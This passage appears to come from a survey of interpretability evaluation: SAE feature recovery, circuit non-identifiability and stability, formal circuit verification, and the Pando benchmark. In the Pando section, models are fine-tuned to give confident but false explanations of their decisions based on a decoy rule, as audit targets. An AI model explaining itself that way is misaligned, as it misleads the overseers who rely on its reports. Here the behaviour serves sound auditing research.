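The paper's own method, ConSDL, did recover the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, which shows that the data were sufficient. ConSDL has no encoder. For each activation, it searches step by step for the combination of latents that gives the lowest loss. It then re-estimates their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which makes them too small, before updating their directions. It also penalizes latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. With the largest dictionaries on a small language model, ConSDL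 took about ten times as long to train as TopK.

A better search helps only if the directions are roughly right. When Choi and colleagues applied one to a trained ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, the correlation between estimated and true feature strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE with 9,216 features, it stayed at 0.05. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. A step-by-step search recovered the active features almost perfectly when it used the true directions, but still fell short when it used an SAE's. Their own method of learning directions failed when there were many features, so using a step-by-step search during training isn't enough by itself.

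ConSDL's near-perfect scores come from artificial data with independent features, which avoids the problem of features that tend to occur together, such as "animal" and "dog". If two features always occur together, no method could separate them from reconstruction alone, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. On real models, Choi and colleagues could check only whether repeated runs agreed, and the agreement was lower than ConSDL's recovery of the planted features in artificial data.

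### Is the test fair?

The features Korznikov and colleagues use are unusually crowded, which weakens their argument that SAEs that fail on independent features would do even worse on realistic ones. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with its nearest neighbor, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would also produce a value of 0.15.

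In compressed sensing, recovering k active features out of m when their directions are known takes a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k ln(m/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate about 920 for 100 active features out of a million, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model. The same formula gives 210 for SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions, and 102 for the test by Korznikov and colleagues, which has 100. This doesn't make the test impossible, because the formula leaves out a constant factor and TopK solved the equal-frequency version. But the test's features are crowded as well as independent, so it is not clearly easier than a real model.

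SynthSAEBench puts SAEs at a different disadvantage, because an SAE with 4,096 latents can't represent all 16,384 features separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Their recovery score averages over the latents, so an SAE that found any 4,096 features exactly would get the maximum score. However, it could often reconstruct better by mixing several features in one latent, so a low score may mean that the SAE did what its training rewarded. Having too few latents can't be the only problem, because SAEs with exactly enough also failed.

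Measured recovery also depends on the chosen similarity threshold. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained 200 SAEs. An SAE succeeded if it matched every feature with a different latent at a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None did, despite nearly perfect reconstruction. In the best setting with 256 latents, about one feature per SAE met the 0.95 threshold, but about 23 had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.90. The typical feature's best match ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, clearly above the chance level, which is again about 0.35.

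Those SAEs were also barely sparse. Between about 75 and 123 latents were active at a time, counting even very weak ones, although at most eight planted features were active on average. Since the space has only 64 dimensions, that many directions can reconstruct almost any vector in it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the weakness of this sparsity penalty than about SAEs that limit their active latents to the true number.

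All of these tests assume that each feature is a single direction, but some of a model's variables may need more than one. For example, small networks that learn modular addition represent numbers on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE could reconstruct the circle well using many latents, each covering a short arc. Cosine similarity couldn't score the result, because no single direction would be the right answer.

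## Different circuits found for the same behaviour

A recovery score assumes there is one right answer. If several circuits explain a network's behaviour equally well, a method can return a good explanation and still score badly because the answer key lists a different one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence singles out one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests for circuits single out one explanation.

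### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers studied a network that had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough to try every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

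They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, the kind of swap that InterpBench uses to train its networks. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

For example, suppose a network computes the XOR of two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and two of its neurons both output a + b. Someone can read the first neuron as an OR gate, true when the sum is at least 1, and the second as an AND gate, true only when the sum is 2, or the reverse. The later layers fit both readings because XOR is true exactly when OR is true and AND is false.

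The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, since an explanation counts as new even if it only swaps two labels or adds a harmless connection to a circuit that already works. But the two algorithms are different, and both passed the same test. A perfect score on interchange interventions therefore shows that an account fits the network, but not that it is the only one that does. Gupta and colleagues used this kind of score to check InterpBench's answer keys. Their extra penalty on components outside the circuit should rule out many alternatives, but it isn't guaranteed to rule out all of them.

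Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks trained on single logic gates, the median number of readings rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because a network that does more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models also do many tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations for them too, but they are vastly larger. Méloux and colleagues also tested a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few small layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits.

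### Do the alternatives exist in language models?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs that both complete the IOI task perfectly but whose edges overlap by only 4.1%. Overlap is measured by the Jaccard index, which ERBench applies to formulas. Sheng and Fu (2026) note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the search penalized overlap. The result therefore shows how different two working circuits can be, but it is weak evidence of how much circuits found by ordinary searches would differ.

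*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the kind of neuron group that an intervention study would report, in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. One possible reason is that many different neurons can change a close decision, since a small effect is enough.

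Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits may still be parts of a single mechanism. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a copying task, in which the model sees a random sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and must continue with "D". They varied how common the words were and ran each extraction three times with new samples. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs. Yet each circuit did about as well on the other runs' test prompts as on its own.

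Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two circuits compute the same thing. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, which is close to what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. With unrelated errors, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of examples, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%.

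Edges shared by most circuits are better evidence. In the four larger models, edges found for at least three of the five word samples recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The heads known to do this copying were almost always among the components common to all five. To check that their method can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models. Their method correctly detected that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

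Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reported less reassuring results for the IOI task in GPT-2. The study tested 15,840 combinations of seven choices that a researcher has to make, such as the type of ablation and the measure of faithfulness. About half, 7,561, produced a usable circuit. Mahale converted each circuit into a standard statement about which layers matter most and how widely the circuit spreads, and 73% of pairs of circuits gave different statements. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers. The median overlap between circuits was 4%, and their behaviour agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

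Some of this comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a third of them had 10. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 200-edge one has an overlap of 5% with it. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still gave different statements, versus 42% for random circuits.

The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method with fixed settings and kept circuits that do the task well. Mahale varied the settings and the standard for accepting a circuit, and almost every circuit passed under one of the four measures. Many of the smallest circuits probably can't do the task at all, so there is little reason to expect them to behave alike.

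### Sampling variation

The researcher's sample of prompts can change the result, just as noise can in equation recovery. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) distinguish this sampling variation from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Either problem could make a result unstable.

When the effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 was measured exactly, one prompt at a time, it typically varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean. Estimates from EAP, a fast gradient-based method, often had a standard deviation larger than the mean, so averaging them over 100 prompts would leave an uncertainty of more than 10%. Edges near the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit will therefore be included with some samples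 of prompts and left out with others, while edges far above it will stay in.

Méloux and colleagues then reran whole circuit searches with EAP and its variants on three tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. In the bootstrap test, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

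| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Oddly, new datasets changed the circuits less than bootstrap samples did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But a new dataset also differs from the old one by chance, so it should change the edges about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size. The paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks, so its results aren't fully comparable with the others.

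Changing the search settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the overlap with a typical circuit fell as low as 0.07 for IOI and 0.09 for the greater-than task. But these circuits were tiny, and an overlap of 0.07 corresponds to one shared edge between a circuit with nine edges and one with six. The IOI circuits also gave a different answer from the full model at least about 70% of the time, so the test mostly shows that bad circuits for this task differ from one another.

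Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap between circuits, and the variation in their errors, over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. They also want researchers to justify their settings and show how the circuit changes with the type and strength of the intervention.

### How the counting rule changes the overlap

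Sheng and Fu use a synthetic task to show that an overlap score also depends on what it counts. They trained transformers to choose the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Given proofs of p and q, for example, the model must combine them into a proof of "p and q". Each problem needs one or more rules. The rules stay fixed while names and irrelevant premises vary, so a change in the task can't explain why two circuits differ. But Sheng and Fu did not build a known algorithm into the models, so they can compare the circuits only with each other.

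They mainly compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model's circuit, and then the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. A group contains connections in the same layer that link the same types of component and have the same relation to the circuits for simpler problems.

| What they compared | Overlap, solved problems | Overlap, near misses |
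|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Connection groups | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Connection groups, chance level | 0.155 | 0.137 |

An overlap of 0.666 means the two models share about eight of their top ten heads. But a head's score is the number of selected connections that pass through it, and many heads have the same score. The software broke ties by taking whichever head came first in its list. If 100 heads tie for ten places in both models, this rule picks the same ten for both, even if the models have nothing in common. With random tie-breaking, the models shared about half a head on average.

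Overlap between circuits is also hard to interpret because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 12 in one model has no particular reason to do the same job as head 12 in a model that started from different random weights. Yet when Sheng and Fu compared models trained from different seeds, breaking ties by list order, the overlap was between 0.53 and 0.95. The highest values are more likely to come from the tie-breaking than from a shared mechanism. An overlap near zero would not show that two models work differently either, because heads that do the same job can have different numbers. A fair comparison would first have to match heads by what they do.

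Connection groups avoid this problem because they don't refer to individual heads. However, there were only 37 to 39 candidate groups, so two models will share some of their top ten by luck. The chance level in the table comes from random draws that favour high-scoring groups. If every group is equally likely, the chance level for solved problems drops from 0.155 to 0.126, and the observed 0.163 becomes statistically significant (p = 0.04). The overlap was clearer for other pairs of models, such as an ordinary model and one with half of its weights at zero (0.326, compared with a chance level of 0.186).

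Chance can also make a method look reproducible. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, the connection groups overlapped by 0.78–0.80, about the level that Méloux and colleagues suggest for a stable circuit. But in the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random choices from the available groups gave 0.75–0.77. Sheng and Fu therefore ask researchers to report a random baseline and their tie-breaking rule along with any overlap score.

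### Reproducibility of features and weight components

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as reproduced if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single latent in the 500-million run. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents were reproduced with 5 million activations, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million.

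These figures show the effect of more data, not how well two full-size runs with different seeds would match. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. The smaller and larger runs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely otherwise. If the runs did share starting weights, some of the agreement may come from that.

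The paper also proves that, under four conditions, the directions found with less data converge to those found with all of it. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. When several sets of features satisfy the training objective equally well, more data can't single one out.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look for mechanisms in a network's weights instead of its activations. Their method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that read from one direction and write to another, and keeps only the pieces needed for chosen inputs. They first tried it on a toy model with 100 known mechanisms, where targeting three inputs recovered exactly the three mechanisms that process those inputs.

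The correct mechanisms were not known for a small language model, so Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether the method gave consistent results. They targeted two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds found very similar pieces. Earlier decompositions of the same model on all of its data had matched less well, with average cosine similarities of about 0.5 between seeds. Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran the method on each prompt separately. Of the 77 pieces from the joint run, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs.

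They acknowledge that a network may do the same job in several redundant ways, in which case the method could keep one and drop the others. Runs with two different seeds might then produce the same incomplete account. A later experiment on a larger model gives stronger evidence. They swapped the output directions of pieces specific to "numpy" and "pandas", and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The method had not been trained to make such edits work, so the prediction could have failed.

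### Consistently wrong and unstable methods

Comparing a method's output with a known circuit can reveal errors that the method makes on every run, which comparing the runs with each other would miss. Suppose a planted circuit has ten edges. Method A always returns the same ten edges, five of which are right. Method B returns eight right edges and two wrong ones, but which edges these are varies at random between runs. Method A is more consistent, even though Method B is more accurate.

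| Method | Average overlap between runs | Overlap with the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B | about 0.47 | 0.67 |

Without the answer key, a researcher would see only the first column and prefer A. With the key, the researcher can see that B is better and that the two methods need different fixes. Each correct edge appears in 80% of B's runs, while each wrong edge is rare, so keeping the edges that appear in most runs would recover the whole circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues raised their circuits' accuracy by about 5 percentage points with this kind of vote. Repeating A doesn't help, because it makes the same mistakes in every run.

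Real methods can fail as A does. EAP assigns no effect to an edge if the gradient is zero at the original signal, and a new seed won't change that. An SAE whose training rewards merging "animal" and "dog" into one latent may do so in every run. In Mahale's study, the seed determined which prompts the search used, and fixing it lowered the share of conflicting statements only from 73.2% to 73.1%, so varying only the seed would have missed almost all of the disagreement.

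However, a planted circuit can show that a method's answer is wrong only if no other circuit is also correct. If the network also contains a backup circuit, a method that alternates between the two will look unstable and often wrong, even though every answer it gives is correct. In small planted networks, testers could search exhaustively for other circuits that pass the same tests, as Méloux and colleagues did for XOR. The testers could then give credit for any of these circuits, much as equation benchmarks accept any equivalent form of a formula.

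## Checking a circuit against a reference program

Testers who want to give credit for every correct circuit need a rule for when two circuits are equivalent. Two formulas are equivalent if they give the same value for every input. That definition is undisputed, although software can't always decide whether two formulas meet it. Applied to circuits, the same rule would count very different mechanisms as equivalent.

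### Two ways to sort a list

Insertion sort takes the items of a list from left to right and moves each one into its place among the items before it. Selection sort finds the smallest item and swaps it into the first position, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it into the second, and so on. The table shows both programs running on the list 3, 2, 1.

| Program | Start | After the first pass | After the second pass |
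|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Selection sort | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Insertion sort and selection sort return the same result for every list, so comparing inputs and outputs can't distinguish them, but an intervention partway through can. If we replace the list with 5, 6, 4 after the first pass, insertion sort moves the 4 to the front and returns 4, 5, 6. Selection sort has already finished with the first position, so it only swaps the 6 and the 4 and returns 5, 4, 6.

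A formula is also a kind of procedure. Computing 2(x + 1) means adding 1 and then doubling, while computing 2x + 2 means doubling and then adding 2. Equation benchmarks treat the two as equivalent because a physical law describes how quantities are related, not how to calculate them. Interpretability researchers need to distinguish them because they want to know which steps a model takes.

It is less clear which steps should have to match. Insertion sort can search for an item's place from the left or from the right. Both versions produce the same list after every pass but make different comparisons. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls it "really a subjective decision" whether two programs are essentially the same.

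Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule could settle such cases. One of their examples is a way to sort exam papers: divide them into small piles, sort each pile by insertion sort, then merge the piles in pairs. With one paper per pile this is mergesort, and with all the papers in one pile it is insertion sort. Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, yet enough increases turn mergesort into insertion sort. Equality of formulas, by contrast, holds across a chain of any length, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.

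Blass and colleagues conclude that the right definition of "the same algorithm" depends on its purpose. A newer paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), proposes measuring a distance between programs instead of judging them the same or different.

### Four claims about one circuit

A researcher can avoid the general question by naming one program, a set of inputs and exactly what has to match. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, does this for the task of closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Let D be a declared set of prompts, c(x) the circuit's choice of mark on prompt x, and P(x) the choice of the reference program. Somani checks four claims:

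- **Equivalence:** c(x) = P(x) for every prompt in D.
- **Invariance:** c(x) is the same for any two prompts in D that differ only in ways that don't matter for the task.
- **Edge necessity:** for each edge of the circuit, there is at least one prompt in D on which zeroing that edge changes c(x).
- **Robustness:** changing each of the circuit's final activations by up to ε, in any combination, never changes c(x).

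Somani checks equivalence with a solver, a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. The constraints encode the circuit's arithmetic and require that c(x) and P(x) differ. If the solver proves that no prompt in D satisfies them all, c and P agree on every prompt in D. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample.

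In one experiment, a candidate program agreed with a quote-tracking circuit on every example in a dataset. The solver, using a small network in place of the circuit, still found an input on which the two disagreed. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the program output a double quotation mark and the circuit output a single one.

Robustness covers infinitely many perturbations, but for a suitable model it reduces to a short calculation. Suppose each mark's score is a weighted sum of the final activations. Let m be the winning mark's lead and w₁, w₂, … the differences between the two marks' weights. Changing every activation by ε in the worst direction reduces the lead by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so the choice is safe as long as

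ε < m / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

With a lead of 0.04 and weight differences of 0.5, −1 and 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.04/2 = 0.02.

Somani first tried this on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, checking a three-edge circuit that closes quotations and a six-edge circuit that closes brackets. All four claims held for both circuits on all 128 possible inputs for each task.

### Rebuilding a model the size of GPT-2

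Ordinary transformers are much harder to encode because attention multiplies activations by one another and the normalization layers use division and square roots. Somani therefore trained a model of GPT-2's size with a different attention rule and activation function, both piecewise linear, and then removed all 25 normalization layers through further training. The final loss was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for a standard model from the same training pipeline.

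Searches of this model found no circuit that was both small and exact. The first bracket circuit was right on every prompt Somani had used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The second was right on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. A 17-edge circuit for quotations was wrong on one prompt in 512.

Somani then built a circuit instead of looking for one, giving two attention heads short programs that use only each token's identity and position to choose which positions to read. Retraining the whole model restored the right answers, but the model learned to do without the programs, so removing both no longer changed any decision. In the final version, Somani trained only the weights that these two heads use to read and write information. One head turned out to be unnecessary. The remaining circuit runs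 from the token embeddings through the first feed-forward block and the other head to the scores for the two marks.

This three-edge circuit satisfies all four claims on 1,280 declared prompts, half for each kind of mark. The target for ε was 0.01, and the least robust prompt tolerates 0.01515. The whole check took 67 seconds.

Removing any one edge changes the circuit's choice on exactly 640 of the 1,280 prompts. The edges form a single chain, so a cut anywhere leaves a circuit that gives every prompt the same answer and is wrong on half of them. The three necessity results are therefore nearly one result. Somani also acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare its decisions with the program's. The circuit was so simple by this stage that the check needed only exact arithmetic and no search by the solver. The robustness result adds the most beyond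 what running the circuit could show.

The proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the one Somani started with, whose attention heads may work differently. It covers only the declared prompts and only the choice between two marks, not the model's prediction over its whole vocabulary. Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample for a very short input outside the declared set.

The proof also does not show that the full model depends on the circuit. Before Somani installed any programs, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct with both heads ablated, and ablating the program heads in the final model gives the same number. The model has another way to close quotations, so an answer key that listed only the three-edge circuit would be incomplete.

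### Guarantees for circuits found by search

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave the network unchanged and verify the circuit during the search. Their procedure tries removing one component at a time and keeps each removal only if a verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays close to the full network.

The first guarantee, input robustness, covers every image that differs from one of three images by at most ε at each pixel. For all of these, the circuit's score for the correct class must stay within a tolerance δ of the network's score. The verifier treats the network and the circuit as one larger network with a shared input and bounds the difference between their outputs.

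The second guarantee is that the circuit's score stays within the tolerance when the verifier ablates the removed components with any values they could have on an image within the allowed range, not just with zero or their averages. This addresses the problem that a circuit can look good under one type of ablation and bad under another, at least for small changes around the chosen images.

The table shows input robustness results for four image networks. The ordinary search applies the same tolerance but checks only the three images themselves.

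| Task | Components in the network | ε | Size, ordinary search | Robust, ordinary search | Size, certified search | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

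All of the certified circuits are robust by construction, compared with 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation. Certifying the ablation guarantee took up to 90 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary search took less than a second.

The low robustness of ordinary circuits is less alarming than it looks, because a search that removes components until the difference approaches δ will often stop just short of that limit. A tiny change to the image can then push the circuit over the limit without changing its answer. Hadad and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under that rule, 73% of the ordinary circuits for handwritten digits passed.

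A stronger guarantee can also make a circuit less useful as an explanation. With ε = 0.05, the certified circuits for handwritten digits contained an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons.

These circuits have no reference program. They are guaranteed to behave like the network, but a person still has to work out what they compute. More than one circuit can also satisfy the guarantee. In a toy example from the paper, the network's output equals its second input, x₂. One component supplies x₂ directly. Two others supply x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", and the XOR of those is also x₂. Either route alone reproduces the network perfectly, and neither has a removable part. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* also notes that both this method and earlier proofs about small models certify behaviour but don't supply a unique correct circuit.

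Verifiers can so far handle only parts of a language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can stray from GPT-2's activations when synonyms replace words in the prompt. They verify each layer separately, using a region around activations observed there. The gap grows in later layers. Training the autoencoder with the verifier in mind lowered the certified bound at layer 6 by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in place. This instability may not come from the autoencoder, since GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

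### Comparing two networks without a program

Sun and Toneva avoid the need for a reference program by defining equivalence through networks. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all of those networks, so their algorithm samples a few by making the altered copies of each model. In each round, a model scores one point if its own copy is at least as close to it as the other model is. Closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two models score s points in total over n rounds, the result is

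1 − |s/n − 1|.

If each model is always closer to its own copy, then s = 2n and the result is 0. If the other model is as close as the copy, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s is about n and the result is about 1.

Adding the two models' points together can hide a difference between them. Suppose A's copies barely differ from A, while B's copies differ from B more than A does. Then A scores a point in every round and B never does, so s = n and the result is a perfect 1. But A's copies are always closer to A than B is, so the two sets of networks are clearly different. Reporting the two totals separately would show the difference.

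This test distinguished between the hand-written programs for recognizing permutations, but those programs may not all compute exactly the same function. As Sun and Toneva describe it, one of them sorts the ten numbers and checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal. It would therefore accept ten copies of 5, because every gap is zero. Random test lists would almost never include such a case, but a solver comparing the program with the definition of a permutation could return it as a counterexample.

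Sun and Toneva also tested language models on the IOI task. Earlier manual studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. The new results agree, with averages of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, models in the same family also share training data and most of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. The permutation networks are better evidence, because networks with the same program varied widely in size and shape.

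### Fixing the level of description

The researcher sets the level of detail at which the algorithm compares mechanisms, knowingly or not, by choosing how to alter the copies. For example, the left-to-right and right-to-left versions of insertion sort count as the same mechanism if the copies of the network may differ in how they find an item's place, but as different mechanisms if the copies must keep every comparison.

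Sun and Toneva prove that some such choice is unavoidable. If two models count as equivalent whenever they match at even one level of description, then any two models with the same outputs are equivalent, because both fit the coarsest description, a single step from input to output. Asking whether some network implements both mechanisms doesn't help either, because one can always build a third network that runs both side by side and averages their identical answers.

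The tester also has to limit how a method may translate activations into the program's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly. One assumption is that a layer's activations still determine the input, so a complex enough translation can compute any variable of any algorithm from them, even if the network never does. In the paper's experiments, such translations reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions for the IOI task in language models with random weights. Linear translations don't have this problem, but they would miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. InterpBench avoids the choice because its designers assigned each variable to a particular component before training.

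A test on a planted sorting network should therefore specify, before anyone runs a method, which variables count, which translations and interventions are allowed, and which inputs the answer has to cover. The answer key might be the list after each pass. An answer that also describes every comparison is easy to score against this key, because the tester can drop the extra variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) does this with bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. It starts from a model with variables for the steps inside each pass, removes them to leave only the successive lists, and then merges those lists too. The tester can't recover missing details from a less detailed answer. "The network sorts the list" is true, but it can't earn credit for the passes because it fits insertion sort and selection sort as well as bubble sort.

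## Pando: scoring an explanation by what it lets someone predict

A good explanation of a network should help someone predict the network's behaviour better than they could without it. Researchers call this simulatability, and a tester can use it to score explanations without comparing mechanisms. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the model would do if the input changed.

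Both forms need a comparison with a predictor who has no explanation, because people can often work out what a model does just by watching it.

### A function found without looking inside

In February 2023 Stephen Casper posted two Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges. In each, he provided a small trained network and asked for the code of the function that had labelled its training data. The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Its labelling function measured how far each image was, pixel by pixel, from one reference image. Images very close to the reference or very far from it got a 1, and those in between got a 0.

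In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper regrets publishing the reference image as a hint because it let one person find the function "just by playing with the model". Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the same challenge by studying the network, which had learned detectors for the reference image and "anti-detectors" for images unlike it. A benchmark that checked only the final answer would have counted both solutions as successes for interpretability.

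### Pando's models and its control

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into a benchmark. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule. In one of three scenarios, the model reads a description listing ten properties of a car, such as its colour, price and horsepower, and says whether to buy it. The other two scenarios are about choosing films and spotting policy violations.

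Each rule is a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the ten properties. A tree with two properties might first check whether the car is used, then compare the price with one limit for used cars and another for new ones. Because the rules are random, common sense about cars does little to help guess them.

A third of the models learned to follow each decision with a faithful explanation, for example by answering "yes, because" and then naming the relevant properties. Another third learned to give a confident but false explanation, based on a decoy tree that shares no properties with the real one. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

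The test has two steps:

1. One language model, GPT-5.1, sees ten inputs with the fine-tuned model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those same ten inputs. It writes down the rule it thinks the model follows.
2. A second language model, GPT-4.1, applies that written rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the fine-tuned model's decisions that it predicts correctly.

The control is an agent that gets the ten decisions but no tool output. Everything else is the same, so a difference in score should come from the tool. Many earlier tests lack such a control. If an auditor can learn a model's hidden rule by asking it, the auditor may succeed without needing the interpretability tool.

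Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let I be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next decision, beyond what the agent already knows from the examples, any explanation and the new input. Then

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2),

with I in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. If the tool adds no information, the gain is zero. But very little information could be enough, since the limit allows a gain of five percentage points when I is only 0.005. The result also applies only to ideal predictors. A real agent could benefit from a tool that merely draws its attention to a pattern in the examples.

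### Gradients help and other tools mostly don't

The table shows the percentage of new decisions that each agent predicted correctly, averaged over all tree sizes. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either way.

| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | Models with no explanation | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the control) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
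| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

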